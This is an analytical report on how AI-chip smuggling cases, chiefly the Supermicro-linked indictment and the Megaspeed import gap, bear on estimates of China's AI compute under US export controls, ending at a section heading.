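# What chip smuggling and export-control cases show about China's AI computing power

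## The export rules, the chips and how to read a case

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and officials have mostly presumed against granting one. Chips have reached China anyway. In the typical scheme that prosecutors describe, a company in a third country orders the chips as if for its own use and sends them on. The number of chips diverted this way is very uncertain. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimates the total through 2025 at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

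The number matters for law enforcement and for checking any promise China might make to cap, declare or pause some of its compute, the computing power it has available for AI. To check such a promise, other governments would need their own estimate of what China holds. Records of legal sales and estimates of Chinese production cover part of this, but both leave out smuggled chips. Nvidia's books may well show a smuggled chip as sold to a buyer outside China. If China left that chip off its opening declaration, comparing the declaration with trade records would not reveal the omission.

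Smuggling cases are among the few sources on these missing chips. They are awkward sources, because courts try people and do not take inventories.

### From Nvidia to a data center

An AI chip, often called a GPU (graphics processing unit), is a processor used to train and run AI models. Most of the cases concern Nvidia's older A100, its H100 and H200 from the Hopper generation, and its newer B200 and B300 from the Blackwell generation. Nvidia designs these chips and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them. Companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus then build them into servers, usually eight to a machine. Large data center operators can buy from the server makers or from Nvidia directly, while smaller customers go through distributors and resellers.

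Diversion, which means sending a controlled chip to a place or user other than the one declared, can start at either point of sale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, modeled two routes in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). On one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and re-export them. On the other, smugglers set up a working cloud business abroad, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and send part of the purchase to China. The cloud business is harder to spot because it has a real data center with real servers.

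Each seller along the chain knows its own customer but may know little about the next one. Financial statistics do not supply the missing information, because the place where a customer is billed may not be where the chips go. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's revenue from customers invoiced in Singapore rose 80% in a year, to $10.1 billion in a single quarter. Nvidia explained this seemingly suspicious rise by saying that such goods are "almost always shipped elsewhere" and that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data center revenue billed there.

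### Counting in H100-equivalents

A plain count of chips can mislead, because the models differ so much in speed. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would perform the same number of 8-bit operations per second. (The count uses "dense" operations, which leave out a shortcut that skips zeros.)

Epoch AI lists 50,000 chips as missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and assumes that 80% of them are B200s. Its figures imply that a B200 counts for about 2.53 H100s, so the 40,000 B200s come to about 101,000 H100e. The other 10,000 chips count for one each, which brings the total to about 111,000. The total would be 50,000 if all the chips were H100s and about 126,000 if all were B200s. Older chips count for less, and 400 A100s in an American case come to only 126 H100e. The assumed mix can therefore affect the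 total as much as the number of chips does, and charging documents do not always give the mix.

The unit measures only arithmetic speed. It doesn't account for memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, or for how fast chips exchange data. US regulators' 2026 rule for the H200 sets a ceiling for memory bandwidth as well as one for processing performance.

### The rules since 2022

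The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. It announced the first general controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), and the chip provisions took effect two weeks later. They covered both powerful chips and computers containing them, so chips installed in servers were still controlled. BIS also extended its authority to certain chips made abroad, which was important because the factories are in Taiwan.

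Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions that stayed within the limits. One limit was on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips pass data to one another. A year later, in October 2023, BIS dropped that limit and added one on performance density, roughly processing power per unit of chip area (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing*, 2023). Officials said this would catch the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. To prevent evasion, the new rules also required exporters, from 16 November 2023, to get a licence to supply any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. This closed off purchases through foreign subsidiaries.

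Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new thresholds. It sold well in China but was slow by the measure above. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth before the ban, equivalent to only about 220,000 H100e. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a licence. Nvidia (2025) reports that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the order, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments.

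Washington reversed course in July 2025 and granted licences in August. Nvidia recorded only about $60 million of H20 revenue under them, because China had meanwhile restricted imports of the chip. Estimates of Chinese compute therefore have to account for Chinese import restrictions as well as American export rules.

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, with a 25% cut for the government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory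 must test each shipment, though it may do so by sampling. The B200 and B300 exceed the ceilings and get no such review. The easier policy also covers only exports from the United States itself, so a lawful H200 made in Taiwan passes through American customs and a laboratory on its way to China. It leaves records that a smuggled one does not. (Licensed H200 sales reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 before Nvidia stopped shipping, as told in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).)

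The latest rule change directly affects the smuggling routes: since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for many US-owned buyers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), BIS cited the risk of diversion, and the rule also sets new limits on renting chips outside China to Chinese companies. When most of the known schemes ran, a seller could ship to a non-Chinese company in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, so the first shipment was lawful if the buyer's declaration was true.

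### What is illegal, and who enforces it

Exporting a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks US law. So does re-exporting one from a third country, or selling one to the overseas branch of a Chinese company, a point that BIS (2026) repeated in guidance in May. Hong Kong counts as part of China under these rules.

Chinese law does not forbid reselling restricted chips inside China, and vendors in this gray market operate more or less openly, advertising and talking to reporters. Congress gave BIS the power to regulate such transfers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the January 2026 rule keeps a presumption of denial for transfers of these chips within China. But US investigators cannot conduct raids in China, so the cases concern how chips left other countries and contain much less about who runs them now.

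BIS writes and enforces the rules. It issues licences, can impose civil penalties, and carries out post-shipment verification, in which US officials visit a buyer to check that the goods are where they should be. Those visits depend on the host government. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to put a company on its Unverified List if the host government stalls a check for 60 days. After a further 60-day process, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, which brings much stricter licensing. These listings penalise a refused inspection, but the chips remain uncounted. BIS is also small for the job, with a 2025 budget that CNAS puts at $191 million to cover every kind of controlled export.

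The Justice Department brings the criminal cases through US attorneys in each district. A conspiracy to violate the 2018 act carries up to 20 years in prison, and a conspiracy to smuggle goods out of the country carries up to 10.

### What a case proves

Five kinds of evidence turn up in the following sections, and they do not carry the same weight.

A press report may rest on documents, photographs or interviews, often with anonymous sources. Reporters cannot compel testimony, but they can talk to sellers in China who are beyond the reach of American prosecutors. An indictment is a formal accusation. It means that a grand jury found probable cause after hearing the prosecutors' side, but the defendants have not yet answered. A defendant who pleads guilty admits particular facts under oath, usually after his lawyers have negotiated which ones. A guilty verdict means that a jury, or sometimes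 a judge, found the charge proved beyond reasonable doubt after the defense had a chance to contest it.

In a physical count, someone goes to a data center and counts the machines. This is the best evidence of what is in the building that day, but it doesn't show whether anyone is guilty. If 50,000 chips are missing, they may be in China, in a warehouse, or in another data center that nobody visited.

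The grades do not form a simple ranking, because a guilty plea can establish who broke the law and still leave the quantity unclear. Axios' *DOJ*, a news report from December 2025, describes an American investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, in which two businessmen had been charged and a Houston man and his company had pleaded guilty that October. The charges against the businessmen were still allegations at that stage, while the Houston man's guilt was established. But the Justice Department's figure for his scheme, at least $160 million of chips that he and others "exported and attempted to export", combines completed shipments with failed ones.

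Epoch AI's estimates reflect such distinctions. In the largest case, prosecutors have charged people connected with Supermicro in relation to $2.5 billion of servers, and Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of that value was diverted to China. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is press reporting about a gap in a count, its range starts at zero. These assumptions are judgment calls, but they are better than treating the two cases alike.

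### Dollars charged, chips ordered, chips delivered

Prosecutors usually give the size of a scheme in dollars, because invoices and bank transfers are in dollars. Converting that figure into a number of chips requires a price per chip, which varies. Epoch AI's case list implies about $25,000 per H100 at the manufacturer's price. On the gray market, one broker's order for 2,400 H100s in servers came to $120 million, or $50,000 each. A "$100 million scheme" could therefore mean 4,000 H100s or 2,000, depending on which invoice the figure came from. Newer chips cost more, but each one also adds more compute.

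An order for chips also doesn't prove delivery, because the seller may cancel, customs may seize the shipment, or police may arrest a broker who still holds the stock. In the Houston case, $160 million would buy roughly 6,400 H100s at the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI lists 1,776, the number believed to have reached China according to the plea agreement. Operation Gatekeeper as a whole seized more than $50 million of chips. Seized chips add nothing to China's compute, even if they lengthen a defendant's sentence.

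The Supermicro indictment has the same problem on a far larger scale. The $2.5 billion is the value of servers that went to a pass-through company, which poses as the buyer for a hidden customer. Prosecutors state outright that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. They also allege that "most" of what the company ordered went there, which implies at least $1.25 billion. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, assuming that half the chips were B200s. In proportion, $510 million would be about 29,000 H100e and $1.25 billion about 70,000. Even if the charges are true, the estimates drawn from them differ by a factor of about five.

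## Supermicro servers sold through a Southeast Asian buyer

The Supermicro case, *United States v. Liaw*, accounts for half of the roughly 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the Californian server maker and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom they call a broker and "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges and awaits trial, and Chang is a fugitive.

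Prosecutors charged each man with three counts of conspiracy: to violate the export control act, to smuggle goods out of the United States, and to defraud the government. They did not charge Supermicro. The indictment refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but the company confirmed the connection the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

### From the United States to China

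*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice press release that announced the case, gives the prosecutors' account of the route. Brokers had customers in China who wanted servers, and Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", what to order from Supermicro. Company-1 placed the orders as if it would run the servers itself.

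Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States. It shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that a logistics company there repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The people involved used encrypted messaging apps to decide how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China they should go.

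Most of this would look ordinary in trade records. The first leg ran between two sites of the same manufacturer. The second was a sale to Company-1, a non-Chinese company, and needed no licence if Company-1 really was the end user. Both legs were illegal only if the people arranging them knew where the servers would end up, so the case against Liaw depends heavily on what he knew.

Prosecutors rely partly on Liaw's messages, which Gerut (2026) describes in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*. In January 2025, after the US announced new restrictions that would start on 13 May, Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" In March, the executive sent him a news article about people accused of routing Nvidia chips to China and wrote that he was very concerned. Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking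 about orders. In August, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about more arrests, and he replied with a row of sobbing emojis.

The January message is consistent with a lawful sale, since any seller might hurry to beat a deadline. The later exchanges are harder to explain that way, but prosecutors chose the excerpts, and Liaw's lawyers have not yet answered them at trial.

### What the $2.5 billion and the $510 million cover

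The larger figure covers everything Company-1 bought from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that "most" of it went to China. In support, they say Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use what it was buying.

The $510 million covers only servers that were assembled in the United States and went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors give it as a minimum.

That short window is a poor guide to the scheme's usual pace. It ends at about the deadline in Liaw's alleged messages, and Company-1 made about a fifth of its two years' purchases in those roughly three weeks. At that rate, it would have bought almost $18 billion worth over two years, seven times its actual total.

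Company-1's purchases were also uneven over time. Gerut reports that it was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, accounting for $99.7 million of Supermicro's revenue. That fiscal year ended in June 2024, so about $2.4 billion of the purchases must have come in the following 18 months.

Even the official statements differ on the number of servers. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a parallel release from the U.S. Department of Justice in Washington, quotes an FBI official as saying the defendants diverted "hundreds of servers". The New York prosecutors' release quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities". If the $510 million bought fewer than 1,000 servers, they cost more than half a million dollars each on average. That is possible for the newest machines, but about twice the average price in Epoch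 AI's conversion.

### Turning dollars into chips

Epoch AI bases its estimate of about 80,000 chips on the full $2.5 billion. This implies an average price of $31,250 per chip, or $250,000 per eight-chip server. If the H100s and H200s cost $25,000 each, as its other cases imply, the B200s must have cost about $37,500 each to produce that average.

The second step, converting the chips to H100 equivalents (H100e), depends on the mix. If half were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes, those 40,000 chips equal about 101,000 H100e. The other 40,000 would be H200s, which count as one H100e each because they have more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed. The total is about 141,000 H100e.

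Changing one assumption at a time gives an idea of how much each matters:

| Assumption for $2.5 billion of servers | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: half B200s, $31,250 per chip on average | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| All H100s and H200s, at $25,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All B200s, at $37,500 | 67,000 | 169,000 |
| Half B200s, with every price 20% higher | 67,000 | 118,000 |

For a given dollar value, a larger share of B200s means fewer chips but more compute, because a B200 costs about 50% more than an H100 and does two and a half times the arithmetic. An investigator who knew only the dollar value could therefore overestimate the number of chips and underestimate the compute, or the reverse.

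Some evidence suggests the shipment was mixed. The indictment names the B200, H100 and H200, and according to Gerut's account of the charges, the servers routed to Chinese buyers held H200s and B200s. Epoch AI also reads the indictment as showing that B200 diversions began in April 2025 and that the scheme shifted heavily to the newer generation. This evidence makes half a reasonable guess but doesn't confirm it.

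Epoch AI's use of the manufacturer's prices is better justified, because the $2.5 billion is what Company-1 paid Supermicro, not what customers in China paid the brokers. At the gray-market price of $50,000 per H100, the same sum would buy only 50,000 chips. The real invoices could still differ from Epoch AI's average, because a server's price also covers processors, memory, networking parts and the manufacturer's margin, and a customer in a hurry may not get a discount.

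A few days after his text about the deadline, Liaw allegedly promised to ship "all your 512 x B200" by February. Gerut takes this to mean 512 chips, which would total about 1,300 H100e. But Liaw may have been counting eight-chip servers, which would total about 10,400 H100e.

These calculations don't account for the share of servers that reached China, which Epoch AI estimates at between half and all. The total would range from about 50,000 H100e, if half the money went to servers that reached China and none had B200s, to 169,000, if all of it did and every server had B200s. The $510 million alone comes to between 20,000 and 34,000 H100e, depending on the mix of chips.

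### The holds and the two company audits

Supermicro's compliance team was responsible for catching this kind of sale. The team put holds on shipments as Company-1's orders grew, and it began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary that cites the indictment throughout. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for its servers.

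The leases suggest that the compliance team sensibly asked where the servers would run. A company that buys thousands of AI servers for its own use needs a place to run them, which is harder to fake than a purchase order. But the leases were also only documents, and the people under review supplied them.

Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Supermicro's staff to conduct the first audit, in late 2024. A second, more rigorous audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors say that the real servers had gone to China by then, and that the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel.

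Afterwards Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses, according to Gerut's account of the indictment. Liaw allegedly replied "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days.

If each of the 2,107 units was supposed to be an eight-chip server, the auditors' count covered about 16,900 chips, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's figure of 80,000. At $250,000 a server, the units would be worth about $527 million, close to the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say left in the spring, though this may be a coincidence. It is unclear how many of the units were fake. The Justice Department refers to "thousands" of replicas over the whole scheme, while Gerut's account of the August audit mentions "hundreds".

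The audit is weak evidence of how good the replica servers were. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro's compliance worker was away from the site during the audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, so even crude replicas could have gone unnoticed. This part of the case instead shows how a buyer can compromise an auditor.

### The Commerce Department's inspection

In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification. This was a more serious test because the officer worked for the government, not the seller. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker beforehand using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers on them. When the officer arrived, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

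It is unclear whether this worked, because the U.S. Department of Justice calls it an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say what the officer concluded. Prosecutors charged the defendants about three months later, so the staging did not protect them for long. By then prosecutors had the camera footage and the messages, and either could have exposed the replicas even if the officer had seen nothing wrong. According to Epoch AI, BIS had also put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 well before the case became public.

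### What a count of boxes can establish

Suppose an inspector arrives with an invoice for 2,000 servers and finds 2,000 boxes of the right kind, each with a matching serial number. The boxes and labels are in the building. But the serial numbers are printed on stickers, which can be moved from one machine to another. The inspector has to assume that nobody has moved them to conclude that the chips are there too.

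This assumption is usually safe for ordinary goods, because a convincing copy might cost nearly as much as the original. But almost all of an AI server's value lies in chips that nobody can see from outside the box. A replica needs only a plausible casing, which is cheap compared with a $250,000 server, and the buyer can use it for repeated inspections.

The same fake machines could have been used in both the August audit and the December inspection, so the second clean result adds less confidence than it normally would. If both checks relied on boxes and labels, the December inspectors would mostly have repeated the August auditors' mistake.

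Company-1 and its partners also had time to prepare. Moving and unpacking hundreds of heavy boxes took a large crew, and Chang allegedly managed the auditors' access to the sites. The Unverified List does little to address this, because BIS's policy is aimed at stalled checks, and a buyer can let inspectors into a staged warehouse without delay.

Storage itself could have been a warning sign. The servers were among the most sought-after machines in the world, and Liaw had allegedly been rushing to deliver them. A buyer that needed them for its own work would want them running, yet in August and again in December the supposed servers were in boxes in a warehouse. This can have innocent causes, such as a delayed building or a missing power connection. Counting servers can't distinguish a delay from a diversion, because it doesn't show whether they have ever run.

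Under a compute pledge, a state that had promised to keep some of its chips in storage could exploit the same weakness by showing inspectors replicas while it ran the real chips elsewhere. The Supermicro allegations suggest that people with ordinary commercial resources can stage such a display with thousands of machines. They do not show that the replicas would fool an inspector who opened the boxes and switched on a few servers.

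### Supermicro's account

On the day of the charges, Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on leave and cut ties with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day. The company presents itself as deceived by its own people, and chief executive Charles Liang called it a victim in a letter that month.

The indictment partly supports this. Prosecutors allege that the defendants lied to the compliance team, and they would not have needed replica servers if everyone at the company had been in on the scheme. But one of the defendants was a co-founder who sat on the board and ran business development, so the compliance staff were checking sales that one of their most senior colleagues wanted to make.

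The independent directors ran their own inquiry with an outside law firm and forensic accountants, and announced the result in August 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that they found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme or that the company had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals. The company disciplined or dismissed several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies.

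These findings are narrower than they sound. The finding about "current" managers does not cover Liaw. A sale to Company-1 may not count as a sale to a banned company, because the alleged crime is sending the servers on to China. The directors gave few details, so outsiders cannot judge how far they looked beyond the transactions in the indictment and "a selection of other customers".

In 2024, after its auditor resigned, Supermicro had a board member examine 11 export transactions. She found no evidence of diversion or of attempts to evade export controls. If the prosecutors' dates are right, the scheme was under way at the time, and a review of 11 transactions could easily have missed it.

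In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It paid a $150,000 criminal fine and civil penalties to two agencies. The authorities did not name Liaw or Liang in that case. The earlier case proves nothing about the present one, but Supermicro had known for two decades that a buyer in a third country could be a front.

Investigations involving Supermicro are continuing. A federal grand jury in New York subpoenaed the company for documents about Liaw and the others named in the indictment, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, asked it for records about customers including Company-1. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the recipient is a suspect.

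### What Sun's plea settles

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026) lists them as the three conspiracies from the March indictment and a further conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. That is six months after Liaw's scheduled trial. Courts often delay sentencing when a defendant is going to testify against others, but neither report mentions an agreement to testify.

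Sun's plea establishes that he conspired to send servers to China without licences, deceive the US government and obstruct justice. After October 2026, the whole scheme can no longer accurately be described as alleged.

Much of the detail is still only alleged. AsiaOne cites the indictment, not anything Sun said in court, for the replica servers and the false statements to the Commerce officer. These fit the crimes he admitted, but he may not have confirmed each of them. The reports of his plea also give no figure for how many servers he accepted were diverted. The $2.5 billion, the $510 million and the claim that "most" of the servers went to China still come from the prosecutors, so the plea makes Epoch AI's estimate more credible but no more precise.

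A jury may not treat the guilty plea as evidence that the other two men are guilty. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). It is for the jury to decide whether he directed Company-1's orders or knew where the servers were going. Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, has not appeared in court, and US authorities still described him as a fugitive in December 2026, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). By then prosecutors had added a third current defendant and alleged a link to Megaspeed, though Epoch AI had judged in April that Company-1 and Megaspeed were probably different companies.

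Rubenfeld (2026) reports in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. The delay came after his lawyer disclosed the grand jury subpoena at a June hearing and argued that Supermicro's response could produce documents that would help the defense. Those documents could also help with the chip count. Supermicro's invoices should list the model and price of every server it sold to Company-1, which would replace two of Epoch AI's assumptions with records, but they would not show how many of the servers crossed into China.

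## Megaspeed and the gap between chips imported and chips found

The second-largest entry in Epoch AI's list, about 111,000 of its 282,000 H100 equivalents, is based on the gap between chips imported and chips found. Bloomberg's reporters added up the Nvidia chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported, and the total was about 50,000 higher than the number Nvidia had found in Megaspeed's data centers.

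Smuggling is only one possible cause of a gap between chips imported and chips found. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department alleged that three men had diverted servers to China partly on Megaspeed's behalf. The allegation makes smuggling more plausible, but the charges concern servers from Supermicro, and most of Megaspeed's known imports seem to have come from other suppliers.

### Owners, sites and suppliers

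Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's findings, traces Megaspeed's later owners. About five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold the subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 her company sold it to a Singaporean shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, a status for companies that rent out Nvidia's chips.

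That same month, BIS began requiring a licence to supply any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The timing may be a coincidence. But if Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, its suppliers needed licences even for chips that never left Malaysia, and unlicensed sales would be illegal even if they added no chips to China's stock.

Nvidia says that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and operates entirely outside China, but C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies trade and company records, describes a complex network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Senator Cotton's office wrote in an October 2025 letter, based on press reports, that most of the company's executives were in China and its chief executive was in Shanghai. The few employees at the near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore said they rarely saw the executives.

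Megaspeed's business was legal on its face. The Singaporean firm rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Its customers are mostly Chinese, and the technology group Alibaba is a major one. US rules allowed Chinese companies to rent chips outside China, so Megaspeed could legitimately need tens of thousands of chips.

Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 but had imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware by November 2025, about 800 times as much. Loans or advance payments from customers could have covered the difference, but Megaspeed has not said where the money came from. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or clear ownership had raised no serious concerns when Nvidia vetted the company, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology*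 (2026).

Epoch AI names Nvidia and Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* describes Aivres as a Californian arm of Inspur, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions.

### How Bloomberg arrived at 50,000

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to MEXC's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a repost of a summary of Bloomberg's December 2025 report. That total comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the company Big Trade Data. Nvidia staff who visited the data centers catalogued servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs" and shared the inventory with US officials.

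Both figures are approximate. Customs declarations list hardware, which someone must convert into a chip count, and compilers can miss shipments. Two months earlier, a New York Times article reposted by World Trade Scanner, *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), had put Megaspeed's purchases at about $2 billion, less than half of Bloomberg's figure.

The gap is more striking for Blackwells than for all the chips combined. They made up more than half of the imports, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand in the data centers. Most of the imported Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published its report.

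A large batch arrived much later, though. In Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, the Malaysian records for November 2025 include at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell product. Nvidia reported the result of its visits in the middle of that month, so its staff may have finished counting before the batch came in. The timing makes a considerable difference:

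| What is compared | Chips unaccounted for |
|---|---|
| All imports, minus Nvidia's catalogue | 50,000 |
| The same, without the November 2025 batch | 32,500 |
| Blackwells only, without that batch, if Nvidia saw 5,000 | at least 45,000 |

The last two results contradict each other, because they imply more missing Blackwells than missing chips in total. If Nvidia saw 5,000 Blackwells, it must have catalogued about 81,000 older chips, but Megaspeed's recorded imports of older chips came to fewer than 68,000.

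The customs records may have missed at least 13,000 older chips, in which case the true gap is larger than 50,000. Alternatively, "more than half" may refer to the value of the imports. At the November batch's price of about $45,000 per chip, half of $4.6 billion would buy only 51,000 Blackwells. That would leave about 85,000 older chips, which fits Nvidia's catalogue well. The second explanation seems more likely, but it is only an inference from rounded figures.

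In both cases nearly all the missing chips are Blackwells, so Epoch AI's assumption that 80% are Blackwells may be a little low. The November batch affects the estimate more. If a GB300 counts as much as a B200, the batch is about 44,000 H100e, and removing it would cut Epoch AI's estimate from 111,000 to about 67,000.

Stanciuc also gives a different account of the 50,000, in which Nvidia told officials how many chips had been *sold* to Megaspeed through its hardware partners, and that number was 50,000 too low. If so, the problem lies partly in Nvidia's sales records. Nvidia could have found every chip on its list without knowing about the others, some of which might have been in the same buildings.

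### Innocent explanations

Nvidia attributes the gap to chips in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a new permit system for exports to Southeast Asia was due to start, though President Trump later scrapped it. A company hurrying to beat a deadline may well buy more chips than it can install, and US officials found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center, according to Senator Cotton's letter.

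But Megaspeed would have little reason to keep so many chips in storage for half a year unless something had gone wrong, such as a delay in getting power or finishing a building. Epoch AI values the missing hardware at about $1.7 billion, and Megaspeed earns money from chips only when customers can use them.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. A count of the chips in those warehouses could have explained the gap, but an official declined to say whether the amount in storage matched the amount missing. Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the products. If that meant 95% of 136,000 chips, 6,800 would still be missing, equivalent to about 17,000 H100s if they were Blackwells.

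The staged warehouses in the Supermicro indictment are a reason to ask how Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's servers. Nobody has publicly alleged that Megaspeed used replicas, and Nvidia's staff should be better than most at recognising one. But Nvidia also had a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong.

Nvidia may also have missed some sites. The list of data centers it gave Washington does not match Megaspeed's public account of its facilities. But according to Stanciuc, two of the eight operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. If they are right, some of the 86,000 chips may not be where Nvidia reported them, which would widen the gap. Alternatively, the operators may have known their tenant under another company's name.

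The chips missing from Megaspeed's sites might not be in China, because Megaspeed could have sold them to another company in the region. For most of this period, it needed no US licence to sell to a non-Chinese buyer. But neither company mentioned such a sale in the replies that reporters quoted, and an investigator would still need to find the buyer.

Customs records can also count the same chip twice, for example when a company moves servers from Indonesia to Malaysia. This could account for a few thousand chips. To account for all 50,000, more than a third of the recorded imports would have to be duplicates.

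A combination of these explanations could account for the whole gap. If 17,500 chips arrived after the count, 20,000 were in warehouses and 12,500 were at sites that Nvidia did not visit, none need have gone to China. The figures that Nvidia and Megaspeed have released do not rule this out, so Epoch AI is right to start its range at zero. Still, Megaspeed could fairly easily produce leases, warehouse inventories and serial numbers if the chips were there. Its silence is only slight evidence against it, because defense lawyers often tell companies under criminal investigation to release as little as possible.

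### The replies, and the shipments after June 2025

Megaspeed denies sending chips to China illegally and says it complies with US export controls and the laws of every country involved. It called Bloomberg's report potentially misleading. Nvidia said in November 2025 that the chips its partners had shipped were "where they are supposed to be".

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. US authorities give the same date, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The $787 million of GB300s arrived five months later. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since let it send parts and replacement components, but more than 17,000 new chips do not fit that description.

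The ban and the imports could both be real, since a server maker or distributor with its own stock might have filled an old order. Nvidia's other statements are harder to reconcile. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. That is an odd statement about a customer it had banned in June, and a year later Megaspeed was still an official cloud partner.

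Whatever the explanation, Nvidia's newest product reached this customer in bulk despite Nvidia's own sales ban. An estimate of the customer's holdings based on Nvidia's sales records would have missed the shipment.

### Hardware in Shanghai

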